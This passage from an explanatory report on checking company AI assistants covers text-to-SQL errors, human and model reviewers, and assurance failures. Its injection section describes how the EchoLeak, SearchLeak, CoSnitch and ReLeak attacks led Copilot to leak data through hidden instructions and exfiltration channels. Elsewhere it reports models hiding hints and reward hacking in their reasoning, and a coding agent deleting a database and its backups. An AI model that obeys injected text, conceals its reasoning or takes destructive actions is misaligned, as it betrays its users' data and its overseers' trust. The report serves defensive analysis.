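Technical analysis is the least practical of the four for a company. Researchers measure activity inside a model, or alter that activity and observe how the answer changes. This might one day show whether the "six months" in an answer about the Leeds lease came from the contract. But suppliers of commercial models rarely give customers the parameters, and analysing a model can't establish what the garage's finance department counts as revenue.

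Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested a much simpler internal signal, the probability that a model assigned to its own query. A randomly chosen correct query had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model eight times and counting how often it wrote the same query worked equally well and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

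### How analysts check an AI's work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023, presented at CHI 2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check an AI assistant's work. The analysts could see the assistant's code, a plain-language explanation, and the data at each stage.

In 41 of 52 checks, analysts started with the procedure, to find out what the AI had done. Those who noticed a problem often turned to the data to confirm it. One found a second brand, Nivea Men, in the tables and realised that the AI had left it out of an analysis of Nivea products.

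The explanation also misled some analysts. One used the AI's code and explanation to work out what the result should look like, then accepted a wrong result because it matched. The match didn't show that the result was correct, because the analyst's expectation came from the same source as the error.

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) measured how well people who know SQL catch errors. Ten people answered 12 questions with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and ten others wrote the SQL themselves. The assistant cut the time per question by 31%, but its users got only 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With so few people, this gap could be chance (p = 0.08), and the results include one session in which the assistant kept timing out. The two groups produced almost the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with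 the assistant and 4.2 without.

One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten assistant users reported 39 instead of 21 because they submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams. All four could read SQL and had the query on screen.

Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to correctness. In the assistant group, 10 of the 23 answers that users remarked on with satisfaction were wrong. Confusion was more informative, since users got 31% of questions right when they voiced it and 67% when they didn't. These remarks come from only four users, so the percentages are rough. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would write fewer wrong queries for people to miss.

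Most practitioners check less thoroughly than the people in these experiments. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) asked 18 people who make data visualisations how they verify a model's output. Eight looked for visible errors, which one of them called "the sniff test", five spot-checked data points, and only two read through the code. The garage's 500 would pass a sniff test because it looks like the figure for an ordinary month.

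*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that its 16 participants trusted the model but differed widely in how much of the work they gave it. Some deliberately withheld context to limit its role, for example to a sounding board. A company that says "our analysts check the answers" may therefore be describing several different practices.

Automatic warnings can direct people's attention, but not always to the most common errors. In the *MUSE* (2026) user study, people tended to act on warnings that came with a ready fix and to leave unresolved those that required knowledge of the business. Yet unverified assumptions about what the tables and columns meant made up 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes. A warning such as "Check whether revenue includes warranty work" addresses this kind of mistake, but it is also the kind of warning people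 are most likely to leave unresolved, because it requires knowledge of the business.

### Readers who do not know SQL

A plain-language description of the query seems the obvious way for managers to check an answer. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with marketing and sales professionals who had no programming experience. They edited each description to make sure it matched the code, repeatedly warned participants that the AI made mistakes, and offered a bonus for finding them.

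The ten participants in the first survey still missed serious flaws. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and half the participants did not notice. Most also did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, a factor well known in marketing.

Participants found errors in what the description said more easily than they found omissions. The missing filter in the garage's query is an omission, so it is the harder kind to spot. "Added up the amounts of all order lines" accurately describes the query that returned 500, but it doesn't mention warranty work. The manager would have to remember the warranty rule unprompted to object.

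Layout may help readers notice simple flaws. When Virk and Liu divided the description into clear steps, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, but only four of nine noticed when each step also listed alternative methods. Other tasks showed the opposite pattern, and the groups are too small to say which layout is better.

A breakdown of the result would probably help the garage manager more than a description of the method:

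| Included in the 500 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Closed retail orders | 300 |
| Closed warranty orders | 150 |
| Open retail orders | 50 |

This makes the omission visible, and the manager needs to know only that warranty work isn't revenue to notice it. Ordinary software can produce the breakdown from the same data, so it doesn't depend on the model's account. The list of filters and definitions that Pillai's GROUND displays serves a similar purpose, provided the reader knows which filters to expect.

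Attempts to display the query more clearly have had mixed results. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a test in which three displays, including step-by-step explanations and diagrams, brought no significant gain over editing the SQL directly. They also cite a 30-person study of a tool that links each part of the question to the matching part of the query and lets the user edit it. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for two earlier tools. The tool helped people compare the query with their own question, which exposes silent errors.

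### Citations and source passages

Now suppose the assistant takes the revenue figure from a document and links to the finance department's monthly review. The link is real, but the passage may give a forecast or a total that includes warranty work. CustomGPT.ai's product, for example, cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers in Do Rosario and colleagues' test. Even if it also cited a source for every right answer, the presence of a citation would raise the odds of being right by a factor of only

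$$\frac{\Pr(\text{citation} \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(\text{citation} \mid \text{wrong})} \le \frac{1}{0.98} \approx 1.02$$

or about 2%. The reader has to open the passage. Invented citations, which made up more than half of those that post-trained models gave in Naboulsi's experiment, are easier to catch because the link or title leads nowhere.

A citation can also be unfaithful, even if it supports the answer. Some software lets the model write its answer first and then searches for a passage that matches. A company can test for this by removing the cited document and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that document to produce it.

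*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a citation can still be useful. In its experiment, 162 members of the public each received 15 answers about science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, and another against three passages that software had chosen for their similarity to the answer. The third group read an explanation by a model instructed to justify the answer.

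The groups' overall accuracy hardly differed, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but they made different mistakes. People who read the model's explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right. The share of wrong answers that each group caught follows from its accuracy and its acceptance rate. Let c be the share of right answers accepted and d the share of wrong answers caught. Then

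$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7c + 0.3d, \qquad \text{acceptance} = 0.7c + 0.3(1-d)$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | about 74 | about 9 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | about 81 | about 16 |
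| Model's explanation | 25.4 | about 40 | about 2 |

The explanations were the fastest to use, but people who read them caught only half as many errors as people who read passages. The explanation readers felt no less sure of their judgements, and they had more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

The passages worked well even though the software found them after the answers were written. Readers could compare them with the answer, whereas the explanation gave readers a ready-made judgement of it. The full text seemed the safest choice for answers that summarised several parts of an article, because three short passages can leave out the part that matters.

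The participants had no stake in the articles, and a finance director might read more carefully. The explanations were also unusually one-sided because of the instruction to justify the answer, but an assistant that explains its own revenue figure is in much the same position. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which presenting the case both for and against an answer reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

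### The model's account of its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether the text accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 questions with hints about the answer, some of them deliberately wrong. When the models used a hint, their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

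Extra training made the model disclose the hint more often, but according to The Decoder, the share of cases in which it did so levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in how the researchers scored them and mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

Both models are old, and the test may exaggerate the problem. Copying a hint takes so little work that a model can do it without writing anything down. Harder tasks may force a model to write out more of its real reasoning, so those who defend reading this text expect it to be more informative on such tasks.

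If the garage manager asks the assistant how it arrived at 500, the assistant generates a new explanation, which may not match the query. The log of searches and queries is better evidence because ordinary software records what the agent did. The model's account is still useful as a list of claims to check. If it mentions closed retail orders, an analyst can check whether the SQL filters for them.

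Asking the model "Are you sure?" is no better. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries, revise them if necessary and give each a confidence score. Accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet 99% of the revised queries received a score of at least 0.9. A newer model's scores might be more accurate, but a company should test this before showing them to employees.

### Models that check other models

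A second model can check every answer in seconds. The standard test of this is *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which contains 2,018 queries, about half of them wrong. Six models judged an average of 75.16% of the queries correctly, and the best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each scored 76.81%.

GPT-4o and Gemini tied on accuracy but made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries but also flagged 31.5% of the right ones. Gemini caught 67% of the wrong queries and flagged 14% of the right ones. Accuracy on this test is also of little use to a company whose assistant is usually right. If 5% of answers are wrong, a checker that approves everything is 95% accurate without catching any errors.

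Both faults in the garage's query are of kinds that the models rarely identified. When asked what was wrong with a query, no model identified more than 14% of missing conditions that the question only implied, or more than 7% of errors in counting distinct items. The models may still have flagged some of these queries for other reasons.

Newer checkers are better, though a badly chosen one can be almost useless. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a checker already in use on telecom customer data. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, the checker, GPT-4o-mini, rejected 77% of the queries that people considered right. It often objected that a query should have removed codes such as "E" and "z" from the results because only A to D were valid. Those codes were legitimate, and the checker had made up the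 business rule excluding them.

On a random sample, the researchers measured agreement with human judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.42, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.93, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.94. Qwen3.6-27B is a model the company could run itself, at about 1/300 of the cost per check.

They also ran the checkers on 106 reference queries from BIRD's financial database. Qwen caught 23 of the 27 faulty queries (85%) and wrongly flagged 8 others. The 85% is probably too high, because the researchers looked for faults only in queries that at least one of their four checkers had flagged, so the 27 leave out any faulty queries that all four missed.

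### Shared blind spots

Adding more checkers helps less than simple multiplication suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors, the three are worth about

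$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

independent judges. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, the same correlation implies that when one is wrong, the other is wrong too with probability

$$0.08 + 0.56 \times 0.92 \approx 0.60$$

If a company's assistant and its checker shared errors this strongly, the checker would miss 60% of the wrong answers, even though the checker is wrong on only 8% of questions overall. The 60% is only an illustration, because choosing between two responses is a different task from checking SQL.

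Researchers disagree about whether using a checker from another company solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's. Richardson's results, the only ones of the three that concern SQL, support mixing suppliers. A combination of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked a correct query above an incorrect one 82% of the time, compared with 77% or 78% for either model alone.

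There is more agreement that the overlap grows as models improve, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. Using a weaker checker does not solve the problem. When Liu, Wu and Fang combined GPT-4o-mini with a better model, the pair did worse than the better model alone. They had more success with three strong checkers that decided only when all three agreed and sent the remaining 10% of queries to people.

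Some blind spots come from missing information, and changing the model doesn't remove them. If neither the assistant nor the checker has the rule about closed retail orders, both can approve 500, so the checker needs the company's definitions too. *Fail Loudly* (2026) found that silent errors persisted when an agent repeatedly verified its own work. Adding software checks on individual operations reduced these errors on three public tests.

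### How many wrong answers remain in use

Suppose a company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and 5% are wrong. If checking catches 75% of the errors, the number still in use is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.75) = 125$$

This calculation leaves out the correct answers that the checker flags by mistake. The next table applies the measured rates of three checkers to the same 10,000 answers. Qwen flagged 8 of the 79 queries that the researchers did not find faulty, a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

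| Checker | Wrong answers missed | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 2,990 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 164 | 1,310 | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74 | 960 | 31% |

The rates come from two different tests, so the comparison is rough. With GPT-4o, seven out of eight warnings would be false, and employees would have good reason to stop reading them. Qwen's warnings would be more useful, but there would still be nearly 1,400 a month. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 350 hours, the work of more than two full-time employees.

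The reviewers would miss some errors too. Qwen would send them about 426 of the original 500 wrong answers. If they read source passages and performed like the people in Irons and colleagues' experiment, they would catch 81% of these, and 156 of the 500 wrong answers would remain in use. If they read a model's justification for each answer instead, they would catch 40%, and about 330 would remain. The checker is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the reviewers see.

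A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by mixing known errors into their work, as Irons and colleagues did. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 75%, but the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. Planting 20 errors a month for a year would narrow that range to about five or six points either side of the estimate. The software must withdraw all the planted answers, including those the reviewers approved, before anyone uses them.

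## Do access rules hold when the assistant reads text from outsiders?

Company assistants read text written by outsiders, some of whom want the company's data. Access permissions alone don't keep them from getting it. For example, Alice in human resources is allowed to open the pay policy, so her assistant is too. This is safe as long as the assistant acts only on Alice's requests. If it also follows instructions in an outsider's email, the outsider can use Alice's permissions.

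### How text becomes an instruction

The model receives the developer's instructions, Alice's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text. If one passage is an email with a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may obey it as if Alice had given the instruction. Hiding instructions in text that the assistant reads is called indirect prompt injection. *CoSnitch* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, contrasts it with direct injection, in which the attacker types the instruction into the assistant's input box. In an indirect injection, the victim never sees the instruction.

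Databases once had a similar weakness. A customer who typed SQL into a form instead of a name could sometimes get the database to run it. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the customer's entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends, but the model has to interpret the marks along with the rest of the text.

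The access check doesn't help, because Alice may open the pay policy. The software confirms this and supplies the text, but it has no information about who prompted the search. Computer scientists call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because someone with fewer rights has got it to act for them.

Outsiders also write CVs, invoices, support tickets and web pages. A data warehouse can contain text from outsiders too. Databricks' Genie gives the model sample values from some columns. If the garage's order table had a column for customers' comments, those values could include a sentence written by a customer.

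### Four flaws in Microsoft's assistants

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed several flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, including the four in the table below. CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and the other three affected Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Flaw | Made public | Data at risk | Click needed | Fixed | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
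| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Anything Copilot had gathered to answer a question | No | May 2025 | None |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Email, security codes, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | One | By 4 June 2026 | None |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Connected email, files and calendars, and past chats | One | 18 August 2026 | None |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | December 2026 | Work email, chats and files | No | 17 September, 11 and 15 November 2026 | None |

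In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker only had to send an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The instruction in the SearchLeak attack came from a link the user clicked rather than a document the assistant read, but the result was much the same. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access to the organization's data". In its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rates the flaw critical, records no exploitation and tells customers they don't need to do anything.

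CoSnitch also began with a click, but one of its three weaknesses was a true indirect injection. A web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise could add instructions to Copilot's permanent memory, and they stayed there even after the user changed their password. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft took about eight months to fix it.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data without the user clicking anything. The same research team had found EchoLeak before the security company Cato Networks bought the team's employer. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the malicious email could sit unopened until the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and that Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three attacks. Cato reported them to Microsoft between 29 July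 and 20 August, and the fixes took four to 16 weeks.

Besides the four named flaws, public databases list at least three others from the spring of 2026 that let an outsider extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot: GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) from March, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) from May. The official descriptions are one sentence long, too short to show whether an email, a link or something else carried the attack. In August, Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single Word document to break out of the closed environment in which Copilot runs code.

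Other companies' assistants have similar problems. Varonis also found that one click could make Atlassian's assistant leak data. That assistant can connect to Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, so a flaw in one company's product can expose data held in another's. Ravia (2025) had warned in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the technique might work on other assistants that use retrieval. Microsoft may be prominent in the public record only because more researchers examine its products, so the record is no basis for choosing a competitor.

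### What permissions still achieve

Permissions do limit the damage. An attacker who gains control of a mechanic's assistant gets what the mechanic can open, which shouldn't include the payroll. Oversharing removes much of this protection. Suppose each employee has a probability q of suffering a successful attack in a given year, the attacks are independent, and each one takes everything that the employee can read. A file with k readers then leaks with probability

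$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If q is 0.1%, a file open to five people has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, and a file open to all 2,000 employees has an 86% chance. The 0.1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which would be false if one flaw exposed every mailbox at once. But the comparison gives companies a second reason to clean up their permissions, besides stopping employees from reading each other's files.

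### Three conditions for theft

A stranger can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that the stranger can influence, and has a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so a company can remove whichever it needs least.

Without the private data, an assistant can summarise a supplier's brochure but can't answer questions about the company's own orders, which makes it nearly useless for the purposes considered here. Even partial restrictions can greatly reduce accuracy, as they did in Google's SynthCorp experiment.

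Blocking untrusted text takes fewer resources, but the assistant would miss genuine messages from outside, such as a landlord's email raising the Leeds notice period to nine months. Untrusted text is also hard to keep separate. If an employee pastes a web page into an internal project plan, software that trusts all internal documents will trust that page too.

The third option is to stop the assistant from sending data out, by blocking web searches, pictures loaded from other sites and outgoing messages. A manager who only wants last month's service revenue loses nothing, since the answer only has to reach the manager's screen. For plain question-answering, the ability to send data out is probably the best condition to remove.

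Closing the exits through which data can leak is harder than it sounds, because they are easy to overlook. ReLeak's three flaws used images, files that Copilot had saved, and code running in an environment that should have had no network connection. Each was a useful feature of the product, so a company that closes the exits has to check them again whenever the supplier adds a feature.

Closing them also doesn't prevent deception, which requires only the stranger's text and a reader who believes the answer. A hidden instruction might change the bank details in a summary of a supplier's invoice. Varonis demonstrated something similar with CoSnitch by planting an instruction that made Copilot say a security flaw posed no risk. No private data left the company in that case, so the three-conditions argument doesn't cover it.

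### Filtering the text and training the model

Companies that want to keep all three conditions usually rely on software that scans incoming text for injected instructions. Such a filter can't block every instruction, because ordinary email contains many of them. A customer might write "Please send me the June invoice," and Alice may want the assistant's help with that. The right response depends on who wrote the sentence and what Alice asked for, and the filter can't determine either from the wording.

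A filter therefore works with probabilities, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and a stranger sends 100 different ones. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one email gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attackers can do better than this, because they can buy the same product and practise on it until an attack works. A filter's score on known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop new ones.

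Filters also make the assistant less useful by withholding genuine messages, and stricter settings withhold more of them as they catch more attacks. If a company receives 50,000 outside emails a day and the filter wrongly withholds 0.5% of them, the assistant misses 250 genuine emails daily, which could include the landlord's.

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. This restricts the assistant less, since it can still read the landlord's email and report the nine months. But training only makes the model less likely to follow such instructions, so a persistent attacker has the same advantage as before. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past Microsoft's defences, about a year apart. These cases show that the defences can fail, but we can't estimate how often from them because they don't tell us how many other attacks were stopped.

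### Restricting what the assistant can do next

Another approach accepts that the model will sometimes obey a stranger and limits what can follow. For the Leeds question, such a system could work like this:

1. The model plans the steps from Alice's question alone, before it receives any outside text. It decides to search for the lease and related emails, extract the notice period and display it.
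2. Software runs the search.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and returns the notice period as a whole number of months.
4. Software rejects anything that isn't a plausible number, and displays the rest with links to the documents.

An instruction hidden in the landlord's email could still change the nine to a three, but it couldn't add a search of the pay policy, because the model that reads the email doesn't choose the steps. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email, which is its main advantage over a filter.

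Some text-to-SQL systems already come close to this design. In Ai's insurance system, the model picks from a list of approved concepts and routes, and a compiler writes the query. If the model never reads the rows the query returns, a customer's comment in those rows can't redirect it.

Such a system is less flexible. Alice can't ask it to "deal with this morning's requests", because the steps depend on what the emails contain. It also can't change its plan when a document points to a better source, so it would lose some of the accuracy that agents in the SynthCorp experiment gained by searching in several steps. How much it would lose depends on the questions.

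A milder version lets the assistant work freely until it reads outside text, then either blocks it from sending data out or asks the user to approve each outgoing message. Approval helps if the request shows exactly what the assistant will send and to whom, but someone who receives 40 requests a day may stop reading them.

These restrictions depend on correct code, as ReLeak showed when researchers got data out of a supposedly sealed environment. But repairs to them may last longer than repairs to a filter, because closing a gap in the network rules stops every attack that used it, while a filter trained to recognise one malicious email may miss the next.

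### Two readings of the record

An optimist can argue that the process is working. Researchers found all four flaws and reported them privately, Microsoft fixed each one on its own servers, and no victims are known. Companies also kept using web browsers and email through many years of security flaws. The researchers have a reason to sound alarmed, since Cato and Varonis both sell security products.

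The pessimistic reading is that Microsoft fixed individual attack routes but left the underlying weakness in place. The ReLeak team takes this view, concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The Next Web similarly links SearchLeak to Reprompt, an earlier one-click flaw in Copilot Personal that Microsoft patched in January 2026. SearchLeak used much the same technique five months later against the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

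The absence of known misuse is less reassuring than it seems, because these attacks are hard to detect. Varonis notes that the outgoing traffic in CoSnitch looked the same as Copilot's ordinary requests for web pages. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone misused a flaw, and d the probability that anyone would have noticed. If nobody has noticed anything, the probability of misuse becomes

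$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With p at 20%, it falls only to 15% if d is 30%, but to about 2% if d is 90%. Microsoft could therefore make the record much more informative by publishing how it searched its logs for past misuse of each flaw, how far back the logs go, and how many customers they cover.

Counting flaws won't settle the disagreement, because the count also rises when more researchers look. It would be more useful to have two teams examine the same version of an assistant without sharing their results. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, a standard estimate of the total is

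$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds six flaws and the other five. If both teams found four of the same flaws, the estimated total is 7.5, and they have found seven between them, so few remain. If they found only one in common, the estimate is 30, and they have found ten. Both estimates are probably too low, because flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. Supervised tests of this kind could be repeated every six months with the same number of hours. Finding fewer and fewer flaws, even as the assistant gained features, would give the optimists a strong case, while continuing to find new ones at a steady rate would favour the pessimists.

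A company choosing between a filter and a restricted design needs a different test. Attackers who know how each defence works should have several weeks to defeat it, and employees should try the same few hundred ordinary tasks with the defence on and off. The company can then compare the two defences by how many attacks succeeded and how many tasks the assistant could no longer complete. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the attacks because attackers choose them deliberately, and someone who has studied 300 failed attempts could still succeed with the next one.

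## Do assurance practices prevent failures?

A company can test a filter by attacking it, but inventories, sign-offs and audits are harder to test because they work by changing what employees do over many months, and many of the errors they should prevent go unnoticed. Most of the evidence comes from individual failures and from surveys, several of which were commissioned by firms that sell assurance or security services.

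### Who found the errors and who paid

One of the best-documented failures occurred in assurance work. In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, to examine a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* calls Deloitte's report an "independent assurance review". The government paid A$440,000 (US$290,000) for it, according to Newsday (2025), and published it online in July 2025. The report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist.

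Neither Deloitte nor the government caught these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media to them. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model and said the changes did not affect its findings. It refunded about US$60,000, according to CFO Dive, so taxpayers still paid about four-fifths of the price. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that a second Deloitte report, which cost a government in Canada about a million dollars, contained fabricated research.

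Looking up every reference would have exposed the invented papers. Checking 100 references at five minutes each takes about eight hours, which is little work for a fee of that size. An accounting professor told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That standard may be too lenient, because managers who check an intern's reasoning usually assume the cited papers exist.

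An older case is more about responsibility than technology. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested to Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could claim the airline's bereavement fare retroactively. Moffatt later learned from employees that this was wrong, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

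In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's main database and all its backups in nine seconds. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) attributes the deletion to a credential error, an access token that nobody had checked, and the lack of a human approval step. The deletion was obvious without anyone looking for it, and the company bore at least the immediate loss. A backup that the agent's credentials could not reach would have limited the damage even without an approval step.

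When Copilot summarised confidential emails in January 2026, the control existed but failed, and customers noticed.

In three of these four cases, someone outside the responsible organisation found the error. These cases cannot show how often internal review works, because public cases consist almost entirely of errors that review missed. When a reviewer catches an invented reference before publication, there is no refund, court case or news story.

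### What the surveys counted

Surveys should be less biased towards famous failures, but their results depend heavily on the question. BSI, Britain's national standards body, polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets for a series of reports that includes *The cost of AI failure* (October 2026). *Human by Design* (2026), a later report in the series, repeats the earlier report's main results. In the previous year, 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure, and 38% had an AI governance programme. BSI sells training in ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits if companies worry about governance.

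Mills adds that 47% of the businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents, but may have mixed up two figures. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) gives 47% as the share of leaders who said in 2025 that formal processes controlled their use of AI. As a figure for incident management, 47% would be a large rise from the 29% in BSI's 2025 poll, reported in AI Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*. Mills also gives an outdated starting date for the EU's high-risk rules.

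Other surveys asked about narrower or broader events. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an IBM-commissioned poll of executives in Europe and the Middle East. Kroll, a consultancy that sells security services, commissioned a survey of cybersecurity managers. The table also includes IBM's data breach study, which the Ponemon Institute carried out.

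| Survey | Who answered | Event | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, 2026 | Business leaders in nine markets | An AI failure in the past year | 75% |
| IBM executive poll, September 2026 | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An AI-related incident that reached the board or senior leaders in the past year | 80% |
| Kroll, late 2025 | 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers in ten countries | A security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years | 76% |
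| IBM breach study, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A security incident involving an AI model or application | 21% |

The figure for incidents that reached the board is higher than the figure for failures of any kind, although such incidents should be rarer. The samples differ, and executives at large organisations may have more incidents to report, but respondents probably also disagree about what counts as a failure. In another survey, in Springer Professional, 95% of executives said they had experienced "negative consequences" from AI. None of these percentages measures how often an assistant gives a wrong answer, because a company counts as having had a failure whether one answer in ten is wrong or one in a million.

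### The figures on access controls

In IBM's breach study, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, such as role-based access and multifactor authentication. This is the study's most quoted number, and it seems to show that controls work. Across all 602 organisations in the study, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*.

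These figures invite a calculation that IBM did not publish. Suppose both percentages refer to the same controls. The share of organisations with an AI incident would then be

$$\frac{0.21 \times 0.92}{0.60} \approx 32\% \text{ without controls}, \qquad \frac{0.21 \times 0.08}{0.40} \approx 4\% \text{ with them}$$

The eightfold difference depends on that assumption. The 92% are organisations that lacked "proper" controls, and managers who have just suffered a breach are likely to decide that theirs weren't proper. If 40% of the breached organisations also had some kind of access controls, and most managers judged them inadequate afterwards, the difference would disappear.

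The study also includes only breached organisations, which can hide the benefit of good governance. If good governance halved every kind of breach, many well-governed companies would have no breach and be left out of the study. Among those that remained, AI incidents would make up about the same share of breaches as at badly governed companies, so the study would show almost no benefit. Companies that run no AI of their own also make a lack of AI access controls look safer than it is, because they have no such controls but cannot suffer a breach of their AI.

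Year-to-year changes don't show whether these practices prevent failures either. The share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38% while the share with AI incidents rose from 13% to 21%, but Ponemon draws a new sample each year. Emerging Europe also notes that the researchers consider its samples biased towards organisations with mature security. The study links identity and access management to breaches that cost about $226,000 less, or 4.5% of the average, but this is also only an association.

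### Companies that look harder find more

A control can reduce errors and still make a company look worse in a survey. The number of failures that a company can report is

$$\text{known failures} = N \times e \times d$$

where N is the number of answers, e the share that are wrong and d the share of wrong answers that someone discovers. Take two chains of garages whose assistants each give 10,000 answers a year. At the first, 5% of the answers are wrong, and it discovers a tenth of them when somebody complains, so it knows of 50 failures. The second has better definitions, which have cut its error rate to 2.5%, and it compares its figures with the accounts every month, which exposes 60% of the errors. It knows of 150 failures. A survey would rank the second chain as three times worse, although it gave half as many wrong answers.

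Silent errors have a similar effect on figures about types of failure. ChatSee, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reports in *New Research Finds Enterprise AI Failures Are Shifting Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) that hallucinations make up less than 10% of the failures it collected. The sample is not random, because it includes only failures that were detected. Suppose agents made 100 hallucinations and 100 failed tool calls. If monitoring catches 95 of the failed calls, which usually produce error messages, but only 10 of the hallucinations, hallucinations will make up less than 10% of the sample even though they are half of all failures. ChatSee may be right that agents now fail mostly in other ways, but its sample can't establish that.

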